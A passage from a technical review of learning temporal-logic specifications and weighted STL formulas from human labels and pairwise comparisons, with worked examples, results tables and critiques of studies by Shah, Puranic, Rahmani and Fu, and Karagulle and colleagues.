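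Another approach takes the scale from the data, as the last column of the table does. *Video2STL* (2026), a method for rewarding robots, divides each formula's robustness by a quantile of its absolute values on a set of reference trajectories. The score then depends on which behaviours are in that set. Suppose we add a fourth run that nobody has ranked, with a robustness of 4 metres under A and an ordinary speed margin under C. Dividing A's values by 4 lowers its score from −1.34 to −1.86, while C stays at −1.39 and now scores higher, although the person's answers have not changed. *PlatoLTL* (2026), which trains agents to follow temporal-logic instructions, sets its initial scale from the first values that occur in training, and describes how the values drift as the agent's behaviour changes.

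Several methods also apply tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. *Video2STL* does so after dividing by the quantile. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) applies tanh to combined robustness values so that large magnitudes do not dominate a walking robot's reward. Tanh limits how much any formula can contribute, but tanh alone does not stop the score from depending on the unit. In metres, tanh turns A's values into 0.76, 0.29 and 0.10, and the score is −1.50. In centimetres, all three values are almost exactly 1, so the score falls to −2.08, the same as with no information. Without tanh, switching to centimetres improved the score.

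A fourth option is to fit β separately for each formula. Measuring A in centimetres instead of metres then makes the best β a hundred times smaller and leaves the score unchanged. However, if a formula orders every pair correctly, its score keeps improving towards zero as β increases. Two such formulas therefore tie, however different their margins, and only the size penalty can separate them.

### Combining comparisons with labels

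If a person's preferences gave a complete ranking of 1,000 runs, bisection could find the boundary between good and bad runs with about ten labels. Shah and colleagues built a learner that uses both labels and comparisons. It keeps the set of candidates that agree with all the answers so far and asks questions until one candidate is left. If the set is infinite, it searches for the smallest candidate that fits. The candidates in their main experiments are finite automata, which can express every property that an LTLf formula can.

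The user sets a penalty for requesting a label and another for requesting a comparison, and the program decides which to request. Choosing the most informative comparison is a separate problem. In one test, a simulated robot had to learn to dry off after entering water and before going to its charger, as in Watanabe and colleagues' experiment. On average, the program needed about two extra comparisons for each label it avoided.

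A second test used the Tomita languages, seven sets of strings that researchers often use to test automaton learners. The fourth, for example, contains the strings with at most two zeros in a row. The table shows averages over 20 trials when a label costs eight times as much as a comparison. We calculated the costs from the numbers of questions.

| Language | Labels only | Cost | Mixed: labels | Mixed: comparisons | Cost |
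|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 28.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 56.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 58.4 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 132.8 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 138.7 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 91.2 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 42.7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 53.6 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 47.3 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 149.6 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 176.3 |

Comparisons always reduced the number of labels, and for language 5 they more than halved the cost. For languages 4 and 7, which needed the most labels, the program requested so many comparisons that combining them with labels cost more than using labels alone.

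A program answered the questions in these tests, with no human participants, and its comparisons respected the target automaton by construction. For the Tomita languages, Shah and colleagues designed the preferences by hand to be informative. Among rejected strings, for example, the program preferred the one that took longer to reach a point where no continuation could be accepted. Whenever the learner proposed a wrong automaton, the program also supplied a string on which that automaton was wrong, which a person could rarely do. Shah and colleagues handle contradictory answers, such as preferring a to b, b to c and c to a, by finding and discarding the conflicting ones. The learner needs more questions as the error rate rises.

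### Ranking demonstrations with given formulas

*Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) uses formulas to rank demonstrations, rather than comparisons to choose formulas. A user writes the STL formulas and draws a graph of which formulas depend on which. A formula's weight is the number of formulas minus the number it depends on. In a grid world, "avoid obstacles" depends on nothing, "reach the goal" depends on avoiding obstacles, and "arrive quickly" depends on both, so the weights are 3, 2 and 1. A softmax turns them into about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each demonstration's score is the weighted sum of its robustness values for the formulas. The user can bound these values with tanh or a piecewise linear function to put them on similar scales.

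The program uses the ranking to build a reward for training a robot. On a five-by-five grid, it needed three demonstrations, one of them bad, while a standard method that infers rewards from demonstrations alone needed 70 good ones. On the larger version of a game about crossing a frozen lake, the program needed five and the standard method needed 800. The comparison is uneven because the formulas already specify what the robot must reach and avoid, while the standard method has to infer this from the demonstrations. The experiments don't test whether the ranking matches a person's. If the user writes the wrong formulas, the program ranks the demonstrations by the wrong criteria.

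*Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2022) describes a method that also learns the order of importance among the formulas. For each demonstration, the method links one formula to another if the first has clearly higher robustness. It averages these links over all demonstrations, then keeps the stronger direction for each pair. It assumes that demonstrators do best on what they care about most. Because it compares the robustness of different formulas directly, its result depends on how the user normalises the robustness values. If a car has a lane margin of 0.5 metres and a speed margin of 2 metres per second, the method ranks speed first, but with the lane margin written as 50 centimetres, it ranks the lane first.

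Puranic and colleagues compared the learned order of the rules with people's rankings. They recorded 15 videos of simulated driving, and 146 participants each watched five of them. The participants rated how well the driver kept to the lane centre, the speed limit and a safe distance, and ranked these three rules. On average, the program's ordering differed from the participants' on 47.5% of positions, compared with 66.0% for a random ordering and 72.4% for a method based on clustering.

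The learned order worked better for training. The program received 30 demonstrations of a simulated factory robot, half of which failed. Trained with the program's reward, the robot succeeded in 79% of trials, against 81% with a reward written by an expert. With a different training algorithm, the figures were 90% and 93%. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023) later used such a graph to evaluate the robot's own behaviour alongside the demonstrations.

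Puranic and colleagues' orderings set priorities among several formulas, whereas Karagulle and colleagues fit weights inside one.

### When two behaviours are incomparable

Robustness gives each behaviour a single score, so any two behaviours are either ranked or tied. People cannot always rank two outcomes or call them equal. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that the Bradley–Terry model, which most methods for training AI systems on human feedback use, assumes a total order. They give the example of a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its owner most wants it to start with tulips and then pollinate another type. Pollinating two types but starting with daisies or orchids is less good, as is pollinating only tulips, and the owner cannot rank these two outcomes against each other.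 The worst outcome is to pollinate nothing, or only daisies or only orchids.

No single formula can represent this preference through its robustness. Giving the two middle outcomes the same robustness would mean that the owner considers them equally good rather than incomparable. Rahmani and Fu therefore learn an automaton that sorts traces into classes, each corresponding to a temporal goal, together with a partial order over the classes. Their algorithm puts traces that the person calls equally good into the same class, then builds a tree of all the traces and merges states where the classes allow it. An answer of "incomparable" helps this algorithm by showing that two traces belong to different classes, but it rules out nothing for Shah and colleagues' learner.

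Learning from comparisons is no easier than learning from labels. We can write any set of labeled traces as comparisons by treating all good traces as equal, all bad traces as equal, and every good trace as better than every bad one. The robot's four traces give six comparisons. An algorithm that quickly found the smallest automaton for comparisons would therefore also find it for labels, which is an NP-hard problem. Rahmani and Fu prove that finding the smallest consistent automaton is NP-complete, but that their algorithm efficiently recovers the true automaton if the sample contains enough comparisons of the right kinds.

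To test how much data the algorithm needs, they generated ten random samples of each size for the bee. With 200 traces, it recovered the correct preference in six of the ten samples when each trace was compared with a third of the others, and in nine when each was compared with half. With 50 traces, it succeeded in one of the ten samples under either scheme. Comparing each of 200 traces with half of the others takes about 10,000 answers. All the answers came from the true automaton and contained no mistakes.

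## How do comparisons set the weights inside a fixed formula?

A designer often knows the rule already and needs comparisons only to learn which way of following it people prefer. Two cars can both stop correctly at a stop sign, one braking early and gently and the other late and hard, and passengers will disagree about which is better. A program can keep the formula fixed and use the comparisons to learn only the weights in WSTL, the weighted version of STL that Mehdipour and colleagues proposed in 2020.

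In WSTL, every part of an "and" or an "or" has its own positive weight, and so does every moment in the interval of a G or an F. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, multiply each value by its weight before taking the minimum or maximum. The weighted robustness r treats thresholds and negation as ordinary robustness does. The other rules become:

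- r(φ ∧ ψ, t) = min(w₁ r(φ, t), w₂ r(ψ, t))
- r(φ ∨ ψ, t) = max(w₁ r(φ, t), w₂ r(ψ, t))
- r(G_I φ, t) = the minimum of w_k r(φ, t + k) over all k in I
- r(F_I φ, t) = the maximum of w_k r(φ, t + k) over all k in I

"Until" has one set of weights for each of its two sides. If every weight is 1, r equals the ordinary robustness ρ.

### The sign guarantee

Multiplying by a positive weight does not change a number's sign, and the sign of a minimum or maximum depends only on the signs of the numbers in it. Negation reverses the signs of both r and ρ. The two therefore have the same sign for every subformula, from the thresholds up to the whole formula.

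This is why no comparisons can make a rule-breaking behaviour rank above a rule-keeping one. For example, some drivers prefer a rolling stop, in which the car slows at a stop sign without halting. A rolling stop is illegal, so it ranks below a full stop however these drivers answer the comparisons.

Weights can't separate behaviours whose robustness is exactly zero, which is a problem for driving rules that require a car to stop. STL expresses v = 0 as v ≥ 0 ∧ −v ≥ 0, which has robustness −|v|, so a moving car scores below 0 and all the cars that stop correctly tie at 0. Karagulle and colleagues replace the condition with an indicator that is +∞ when the car is stationary and −∞ when it is moving. Because +∞ doesn't affect a minimum, the rest of the formula can rank the cars that stop, while a car that doesn't stop scores −∞.

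### One comparison and two weights

Suppose a robot must keep a minimum clearance from the spill and arrive before a deadline. Let x be its clearance beyond the minimum, in tenths of a metre, and y the number of seconds to spare. The rule is (x ≥ 0) ∧ (y ≥ 0). A careful run has (x, y) = (4, 1) and a quick run has (2, 3). Their ordinary robustness values are 1 and 2, so the quick run ranks higher, but a person prefers the careful one. The weighted values are

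- careful run: min(4w₁, w₂)
- quick run: min(2w₁, 3w₂)

For the careful run to score higher, w₂ must exceed the smaller of 2w₁ and 3w₂. It cannot exceed 3w₂, so it must exceed 2w₁. This condition is also sufficient because 4w₁ always exceeds 2w₁. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, the careful run scores 3 and the quick run scores 2.

The person cares about clearance, but the larger weight is on time. An "and" takes the smallest of its parts' weighted values, so a large weight on a positive value makes that part less likely to decide the result. Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues warn in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* that the size of a weight is hard to interpret, because in other formulas the part with the larger weight decides the result.

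The larger weight also decides the comparison when both runs break the rule. In the table, one run passes a tenth of a metre too close to the spill and another arrives a second late. The last column uses the original definition by Mehdipour and colleagues, which scales the weights to add up to 1, then multiplies each negative part by its weight and each positive part by 1 minus its weight.

| Run | x, y | Ordinary robustness | Multiplied by weights 1 and 3 | Original definition, weights ¾ and ¼ |
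|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | 4, 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| quick | 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| too close | −1, 5 | −1 | −1 | −0.75 |
| late | 5, −1 | −1 | −3 | −0.25 |

Both definitions are consistent with the person's answer, but they rank the two rule-breaking runs in opposite orders. If an obstacle made it impossible to meet both conditions, a planner that maximises the multiplied version would pass too close to the spill, although the person asked for more clearance. A planner that maximises the original would arrive late instead. The sign guarantee doesn't cover this case, and comparisons between rule-keeping runs give no evidence about it.

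### The learning problem

Given a set of comparisons, the program looks for the weights w that maximise

the number of pairs with r(preferred, w) > r(other, w)

The best weights are those that match the person's preference in the most pairs. If some weights fit every answer, the best weights match all the pairs. A pair in which the person prefers a rule-breaking behaviour to a rule-keeping one counts as wrong under all weights, so it doesn't affect which weights are best.

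The count stays flat over whole regions of weights and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The problem is also non-convex, so weights halfway between two good solutions can be worse than either. Suppose the person also prefers (1, 4) to (3, 2), because they like a run that does very well on one condition. By the same reasoning as before, this requires w₁ > 2w₂. The weights (1, 3) match one answer and the weights (3, 1) match the other, but their midpoint, (2, 2), matches neither. No weights match both answers. Karagulle and colleagues have since studied which rankings a formula's weights can produce.

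Scaling every robustness value by the same positive number never changes a ranking, so the program doesn't have to search all positive weights. Karagulle and colleagues prove that if any weights match every answer, some weights between 0 and 1 do too. The proof moves the scale of the weights up through the formula. Their example formula applies F over four moments to an "and". The moments have weights 1.5, 0.3, 3 and 1.2, and the parts of the "and" have weights 1 and 2.

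1. Divide the weights of the "and" by the larger one, 2, which gives 0.5 and 1.
2. Multiply the weights of the F by 2 to compensate, which gives 3, 0.6, 6 and 2.4. The robustness of every signal is the same as before.
3. Divide the weights of the F by the largest one, 6, which gives 0.5, 0.1, 1 and 0.4. Every robustness value is now a sixth of what it was, so the ranking is unchanged.

The search region is now a box with one dimension per weight, and there can be many weights. Over three moments, the robot's objective F_I (x ≤ 0.5) ∧ G_I (y ≥ 0.2) has eight weights, two for the "and" and three for each temporal operator. Over 100 moments, it has 202.

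### Random sampling

The simplest solver draws sets of weights uniformly from the box and keeps the set that orders the most pairs correctly. Karagulle and colleagues draw 1,000 sets. They also want the robustness values in each pair to differ by more than 5% of the range over all signals, so that a planner using the formula reflects the preferences more reliably.

In the robot example, w₂ > 2w₁ holds in a quarter of the box, so sampling finds suitable weights almost at once. If we measure clearance in millimetres instead of tenths of a metre, the condition becomes w₂ > 200w₁. Adjusting the weights can compensate for the change of unit, so the formula can still produce the same rankings. But the change makes suitable weights harder to find by sampling, because the condition now holds in only 1/400 of the box, and 1,000 draws have an 8% chance of missing it.

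### Smoothed gradients

Another solver replaces the count with a smooth function and applies gradient descent. For each pair, its loss includes the term

1 / (1 + exp(M(r(preferred) − r(other) − ε)))

This term is close to 0 when the preferred behaviour leads by clearly more than ε and close to 1 when it trails. A second term discourages the weights from growing far beyond their starting size. The solver replaces each minimum and maximum with a smooth approximation.

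Both replacements involve a trade-off. A large M makes the loss match the count more closely, but it also makes the loss almost flat away from the jumps, so gradient descent has little slope to follow. A softer minimum and maximum help the method converge, but they can give a robustness value the wrong sign, which breaks the guarantee. Karagulle and colleagues ran the method from eleven starting points for each training set. It was much slower than sampling, and too slow to use for the more complicated of their two driving rules.

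### An exact program

In 2025, Karagulle and colleagues rewrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program. A solver can then prove that no other weights order more pairs correctly, which sampling and gradient descent cannot do.

The weights are hard to set because they multiply one another when a measurement passes through several weighted operators. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums. The logarithm is an increasing function, so it preserves both the ranking of two positive values and the choice made by a minimum or maximum. However, it is defined only for positive numbers, and a signal that satisfies the whole formula can still violate parts of it, which gives those parts negative values.

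The solution is to remove those parts first. The 2025 paper uses the formula F_[3,5] (0 ≤ σ ≤ 5) and a signal σ with readings −1, 4 and 2 at moments 3, 4 and 5. Let a and b be the weights on σ ≥ 0 and σ ≤ 5, and let u₃, u₄ and u₅ be the weights on the moments. The weighted robustness is the largest of

- u₃ · min(−a, 6b)
- u₄ · min(4a, b)
- u₅ · min(2a, 3b)

The value for moment 3 is negative for all positive weights, and the other two are positive, so moment 3 can never determine the maximum. The program deletes it. The logarithm of the robustness is then the larger of

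- log u₄ + min(log a + log 4, log b)
- log u₅ + min(log a + log 2, log b + log 3)

The unknowns are now the logarithms of the weights, and they appear only in sums. Integer variables record which term each minimum or maximum selects and which pairs are ranked correctly. For a signal that violates the formula, the program instead uses the absolute values of the negative parts and swaps minimum and maximum.

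Karagulle and colleagues prove that neither step changes which weights are best. The solver is guaranteed to find the best weights only if it finishes. In a test on Formula 1 races, they set a four-hour limit and used the best solution found by then, which may not be optimal.

### Eight people and two driving scenarios

Karagulle and colleagues (2024) tested the method with eight participants, all aged 25 to 35. The test used two scenarios, one with a car approaching a stop sign and one with a car approaching a crosswalk while a pedestrian was crossing. The researchers simulated 100 trajectories per scenario, all of which obeyed the rule, and formed 50 pairs of trajectories that were different enough to tell apart. Participants chose the trajectory they preferred from each pair.

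For each participant, the researchers randomly split the 50 answers into 35 for training and 15 for testing, and repeated this ten times. They compared their method with a Bradley–Terry model and a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Both baselines described each trajectory by its signal strength in five frequency bands and its ordinary robustness. The table gives the average share of pairs that each method ordered correctly.

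| Method | Stop sign, training | Stop sign, test | Pedestrian, training | Pedestrian, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSTL, random sampling | 81.2% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| WSTL, smoothed gradients | 80.2% | 72.4% | not run | not run |
| Bradley–Terry | 82.7% | 75.7% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 78.9% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

Eight people with 15 test questions each give 120 test answers per round. Sampling beats the support vector machine by less than one of these answers for the stop sign and by about three for the pedestrian crossing. The ten rounds reuse the same 50 answers per person, so they add less evidence than ten separate tests would. The results support the claim that a weighted formula predicts preferences about as well as the baselines, but there are too few answers to establish that it predicts them better.

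Some of the errors probably come from the participants. They answered the stop-sign questions twice, and all the methods predicted test answers less well for participants who were less consistent.

A follow-up study by Karagulle and colleagues used adaptively chosen questions and had 11 participants in a driving simulator. The learned weights agreed with 94% of the training answers and 79% of the answers to three further questions per person and scenario. These questions compared the trajectory that the learned formula ranked highest with the lowest-ranked, the middle-ranked and a random one, so at least one comparison should have been easy.

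### Safe against unsafe behaviour

The participants saw only trajectories that obeyed the rules. To test the methods on unsafe behaviour, Karagulle and colleagues simulated 100 trajectories that broke the stop-sign rule and paired each with one that obeyed it. They trained each method on one participant's answers, then again with 50 of the new pairs added, always marking the safe trajectory as preferred. The table shows how often each method ranked the safe trajectory higher in the pairs left for testing.

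| Method | Trained on safe pairs only | Trained with 50 safe–unsafe pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| WSTL, random sampling | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine | 31% | 100% |

WSTL's 100% follows from the sign guarantee, so the experiment could not have produced any other result. The baselines' scores are more informative. Without unsafe examples, both baselines chose the unsafe trajectory more than half the time, even though ordinary robustness, one of their inputs, would have identified it. Adding unsafe examples largely fixed this, but those examples came from a simulator and may not resemble real violations. The baseline scores also come from only one participant and one scenario.

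A simpler program could match the 100% WSTL result by discarding every trajectory that breaks the rule and ranking the rest with a support vector machine, but the paper did not test this design. A weighted formula has the advantage that planners built for STL can maximise its robustness directly.

In either design, safety depends on the rule that somebody wrote. The stop-sign rule in the 2024 paper is

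F G (x − x_stop ≥ 0 ∧ v = 0) ∧ G (v ≥ 0)

where x is the car's position and v its speed. On a finite recording, F G φ means that φ holds at the last moment. A car that stops at the sign and then drives on therefore violates this rule, unless the recording ends while it is still stationary. The follow-up study used F G_[0,1] (v = 0) instead, which requires only a stop of a fixed length at some point.

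The position condition in the stop-sign rule seems to conflict with the paper's text, which says that the car must stop before the sign. In the pedestrian rule, x − x_cross ≤ 0 describes a car that has not yet passed the crosswalk. Read the same way, the stop-sign rule requires the car to stop at or beyond the sign. This may be a misprint or a different choice of direction for x. If the inequality is reversed, every illegal stop would rank above every legal one, and no comparisons could correct this, because the sign guarantee applies to whatever formula the program receives.

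An exact rule can also be too sensitive. In the follow-up study, one participant's learned weights ranked a trajectory fourth of 17, but adding slight random noise made the trajectory break the rule and moved it to last. Karagulle and colleagues count this as an advantage because the ranking responds to safety violations. However, noise in a speed measurement almost always makes v nonzero, so a sensor error can have the same effect as a failure to stop.

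### Changing one answer

A planner can use the learned weights to produce new behaviour, as Mehdipour and colleagues showed in 2020 with weights set by hand. A robot had to visit region A or region B, then reach region C, while avoiding an unsafe square between A and B. The two regions were placed symmetrically so that neither route had an advantage. The planned path went through A when A had twice the weight of B, and through B when the weights were swapped. In an "or" between alternatives that the robot can satisfy, a larger weight makes an alternative more attractive.

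Karagulle and colleagues used the same regions to test whether learned weights have a similar effect. They generated ten paths from random weights and grouped them into five pairs. They made three sets of answers: an original set, a copy with one answer flipped, and a copy with all five reversed. For each set, the mixed-integer program learned the weights, and a planner found the path with the highest weighted robustness. The three paths differed, and the researchers conclude that the method responds to even small changes in preference.

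However, five answers only loosely determine the weights. The formula has at least 70 weights, since it checks the unsafe square and the outer boundary at 21 moments each and has 11 possible moments for each of its two visits. Many sets of weights are likely to respect the same five answers, and they can lead to different paths. The paper does not report how much the path changes between such sets, so some of the difference between the three paths may come from which set the solver returned. No one compared the new paths to check that flipping an answer moved the robot towards what the new answer favoured.

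## What does the choice of template decide in advance?

The template limits which formulas a learner can return from labels, because labels can only pick a formula from the set that the learner searches. Comparisons can only adjust the weights of a formula that somebody has already written, so the template also limits which rankings of behaviours that formula can produce. More data cannot make up for a template that leaves out what a person wants.

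### Common templates and what they leave out

*Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) catalogues formula shapes that recur when engineers check programs. "Absence" means something never happens, "existence" that it happens at least once, and "universality" that it holds throughout. "Response" means one event always follows another, and "precedence" that one event never happens unless another has happened first. Other patterns count occurrences or chain several events. The user also chooses a scope, the part of the run where the pattern must hold, such as everything before a given event.

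Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, and 511 of them (92%) matched a pattern in their catalogue. They matched generously, counting variants of the patterns and about ten specifications that contained errors but had a clear intent. A learner limited to the catalogue could never return the other 44. The survey covers what engineers wrote for verification tools, so the figure may differ for what people want from a robot.

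The catalogue may also have changed what people wrote. The group, its students and its collaborators wrote 165 of the specifications before the catalogue existed and 139 afterwards. All the later ones matched a pattern, and 33% applied to only part of a run, compared with 5% of the earlier ones. The patterns may have helped people state requirements they would otherwise have found too hard to write, or people may have chosen requirements that the catalogue made easy to write.

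The task-ordering template that Shah and colleagues used for setting dinner tables joins conditions that must always hold, subtasks to complete and orderings of two subtasks, with "a before b" written as ¬b U a. The user supplies the propositions and says which are conditions and which are subtasks, so the learner only chooses subsets of these lists. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) uses the same template for all its candidate formulas. The template cannot count visits, and it cannot express a choice between two subtasks unless the user defines a proposition for the choice. It also lacks the response pattern, "whenever p happens, q follows", which accounted for 44% of the specifications in Dwyer and colleagues' survey.

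A prior can narrow the template further. One of Shah and colleagues' priors allows only formulas that put all the subtasks in one fixed order. In one of their tests, an agent had to visit three of five places in a set order and the other two at any time. That prior gives the true formula zero probability, so no number of demonstrations could have recovered the formula. They did not use that prior in this test.

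In parametric STL, the template fixes the formula's shape and only the numbers are learned, so the learned formula leaves out any quantity that isn't in the template. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* shows this with 20 paths around an obstacle. Its simplest template bounded one coordinate, and TeLEx returned G (−0.35 < x < 3.16), which all 20 paths satisfy. Like the single box around all the paths, this template has no term for the distance to the obstacle, so no choice of numbers could make the formula require a robot to avoid it.

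The template with two boxes failed for a different reason. The learned formula required x < 1.69 until step 18 and x > 2.16 from step 15, which no path can do. The template also allowed the first box to end at step 12 and the second to start at step 20, but the search did not find these suitable values. This failure was easy to notice because no path satisfied the formula, whereas the fit did not reveal the missing obstacle.

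### When a good fit hides a missing formula

The robot's four labeled traces show how this can happen. Suppose a designer uses the task-ordering template and must decide where the spill belongs. For each of two reasonable choices, the table gives the only consistent formula, up to logical equivalence.

| What the designer lists | Consistent formula | Verdict on (∅, g, s) |
|---|---|---|
| "not in the spill" as a condition, the goal as a subtask | F g ∧ G ¬s | bad |
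| the goal and the spill as two subtasks to put in order | ¬s U g | good |

In both cases the learner finds one formula that fits every label, but the two formulas disagree on the trace (∅, g, s). Only the designer's list determines which one the learner returns. A wrong hint from a person can exclude the intended formula in the same way.

Suppose the designer meant ¬s U g but listed the spill as a condition. The designer can't discover the mistake from good runs that stay out of the spill after arriving. It shows up when the run (∅, g, s) is labeled good, because none of the four formulas that the template allows then fits all five labels. But tolerating wrong labels can hide a wrong template. If the learner accepts a loss of 0.2, it can return F g, which gets one of the five labels wrong. That formula ignores the spill and treats (s, ∅, g) as a labeling error.

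### What happened when researchers loosened a template

*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025) measured the effect of a template directly. Its formulas describe the relative positions of objects in a box and do not involve time, but the learner faces the same choice of template. Thirty-five participants looked at eight pictures of red, green and blue objects in a box, then each packed eight boxes, following any patterns they had noticed.

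The learner listed short clauses joined by "or" and kept those true of all eight of a participant's boxes. It then discarded clauses that random placements would probably satisfy too. The template required all parts of a clause to describe the same colour of object, and required the clause to use contact ("touches") or direction ("lies north of"), but not both. Cuellar and colleagues compared this with a looser template that dropped the colour requirement and a stricter one that banned "lies north of" and "lies south of". Overlap in the table is the number of clauses that two results share, divided by the number that appear in either.

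| Template | Formulas checked | Time | Overlap with the original result |
|---|---|---|---|
| stricter | 29,559 | 2.56 s | 0.76 |
| original | 48,967 | 4.46 s | 1 |
| looser | 470,465 | 60.63 s | 1 |

With the looser template, the search checked about ten times as many formulas and took about 14 times as long. It returned the same specification as with the original template for every participant.

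This may not happen elsewhere, because the demonstrations suited the original template. Cuellar and colleagues had produced the pictures from 12 rules, such as "blue objects lie north of red ones" and "every red object touches another red object", all of which fit that template. Participants were copying those patterns, so there was probably little more to find with the looser template. The learner also skips any clause implied by one it has already kept, which removes many of the extra candidates. The looser template still keeps contact and direction separate, so the learner could not have found a rule that combines them under either template.

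With the original template, every participant's specification included a real rule, that blue objects lie north of red ones. The stricter template could not express this rule, yet every clause it returned still fit all the boxes. Cuellar and colleagues present such restrictions as a way to remove rules that an operator does not want, but the same restriction would also remove a wanted rule, and the fit would not show that it was missing.

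### Which rankings can a weighted formula produce?

Learning from comparisons keeps the formula fixed and adjusts its weights, which change only how it ranks signals. In 2026, Karagulle and colleagues asked which rankings the weights can produce. A ranking here has no ties, so four signals can be ranked in 24 ways. A formula is *rank-realizable* over a set of signals if, for every ranking of the set, some choice of positive weights produces it. The *rank-capacity* of a formula is the size of the largest set over which it is rank-realizable.

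Weights never change the sign of robustness, so no choice of weights can rank a signal that violates the formula above one that satisfies it. With three satisfying signals and two violating ones, at most 3! × 2! = 12 of the 120 rankings are possible. The more interesting limits apply to rankings among signals that all satisfy the formula or all violate it.

Karagulle and colleagues use the example φ = (x ≥ 0) ∧ (y ≥ 0) with four signals, each measured at one moment: (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). The weighted robustness is min(w₁x, w₂y), so only the ratio w₂/w₁ affects the signals' ranking.

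| w₂/w₁ | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| below 1/16 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 1/16 to 1/4 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| 1/4 to 1 | 3, 2, 4, 1 |
| 1 to 4 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| 4 to 16 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| above 16 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Each pair of signals changes places in the ranking at most once as the ratio grows. Four signals form six pairs, so this formula can produce at most seven rankings of any four signals. Karagulle and colleagues report seven for this set, but the table has only six, because signals 1 and 4 change places at the same ratio as signals 2 and 3. Their list includes the rankings 3, 2, 1, 4 and 2, 3, 4, 1, which are impossible because each would need a ratio both above and below 1. Either way, the formula cannot produce most of the 24 possible rankings. For example, no weights reproduce the ranking of a person who likes extremes and puts signals 1 and 4 above signals 2 and 3. With three signals, the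 formula can produce at most four of the six rankings, so its rank-capacity is two.

The formula φ ∨ φ is true of exactly the same signals as φ. Each copy of φ has its own weights, and the robustness is the larger of the two copies' values. For any four scores r₁ to r₄ between 1/4 and 1, let x have weight 8r₄ and y have weight r₃/2 in the first copy, and let x have weight r₂/2 and y have weight 8r₁ in the second.

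| Signal | First copy | Second copy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (8, 1/8) | r₃/16 | r₁ | r₁ |
| 2: (2, 1/2) | r₃/4 | r₂ | r₂ |
| 3: (1/2, 2) | r₃ | r₂/4 | r₃ |
| 4: (1/8, 8) | r₄ | r₂/16 | r₄ |

Each signal gets exactly the score chosen for it, so all 24 rankings are possible. Extra weights alone do not explain this, because φ ∧ φ also has two copies of φ but allows no more rankings than φ does. The robustness of φ ∧ φ is a minimum of two minimums, which simplifies to the same form, min(ax, by), with one number for x and one for y.

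Labels cannot distinguish φ ∨ φ from φ, because the same signals satisfy both formulas. A learner that prefers short formulas therefore returns φ, which has three nodes instead of seven, but loses 18 of the 24 rankings.

No simple rule predicts which repetitions help. Karagulle and colleagues showed that (x ≥ 0) ∨ (y ≥ 0) has a rank-capacity of at least two. Joining two copies of the formula with "or" left this lower bound at two, while joining them with "and" raised it to four.

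### One decisive measurement per signal

Checking rankings one at a time quickly becomes impractical, because 12 signals can be ranked in 479,001,600 ways. Karagulle and colleagues instead look for a single set of weights that proves all the rankings are possible. These weights must give every signal a robustness of 1. Each signal's robustness must also come from exactly one combination of threshold and moment, and no two signals may share a combination.

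If such weights exist, a small change to the weight on one signal's decisive threshold moves that signal slightly above or below 1 and leaves the others unchanged, so small changes can put the signals in any order. In the φ ∨ φ example, setting r₁ through r₄ to 1 gives such a certificate. Signal 1 depends on y in the second copy, signal 2 on x in the second copy, signal 3 on y in the first, and signal 4 on x in the first.

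A mixed-integer program searches for the certificate by maximising the margin by which all the other thresholds miss being decisive. A positive margin proves that every ranking is possible. The program's constraints must also account for weights that several thresholds share. For instance, in G_[0,1] φ, the ratio between the total weights on x and y must be the same at both moments, so the program cannot set the four totals independently.

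Karagulle and colleagues applied the test to the navigation task in which a robot visits region A or B and then region C. They generated 12 paths from random weights, and the program found no certificate. They expected this because several of the paths differ very little, which makes it hard to put them in every possible order. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so the formula might still be able to produce every ranking of the 12 paths.

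To find a lower bound on rank-capacity, the program also chooses the signals. It found 45 signals over which the navigation formula is rank-realizable. This was the largest number it could handle within an hour, so the true capacity may be higher. However, the chosen signals do not have to obey the robot's dynamics, so a real robot may not be able to produce 45 paths that the formula can rank freely.

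This makes wrong predictions hard to interpret. Those in the stop-sign study might come from inconsistent answers, an incomplete search, or preferences that the formula cannot express, whatever its weights.

### Leaving one clause out of a racing formula

In their 2025 paper, Karagulle and colleagues tested a weighted formula on Formula 1 results. They wanted to use past races on one track to learn weights that rank the cars in a new race by finishing order. They trained on the Monza Grand Prix of 2021, 2022 and 2024 and tested on 2025, leaving out 2023 because a false start had shortened the race from 53 laps to 51.

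The formula joins five clauses with "and":

- **Progress:** the car completes some share of the laps.
- **Grid:** the car starts in position 20 or better.
- **Gap:** the car's lap time is at most 30 seconds slower than that of the car in front.
- **Lap time:** each lap takes at most 150 seconds, after corrections for fuel and pit stops.
- **Pit stops:** each stop takes at most 30 seconds.

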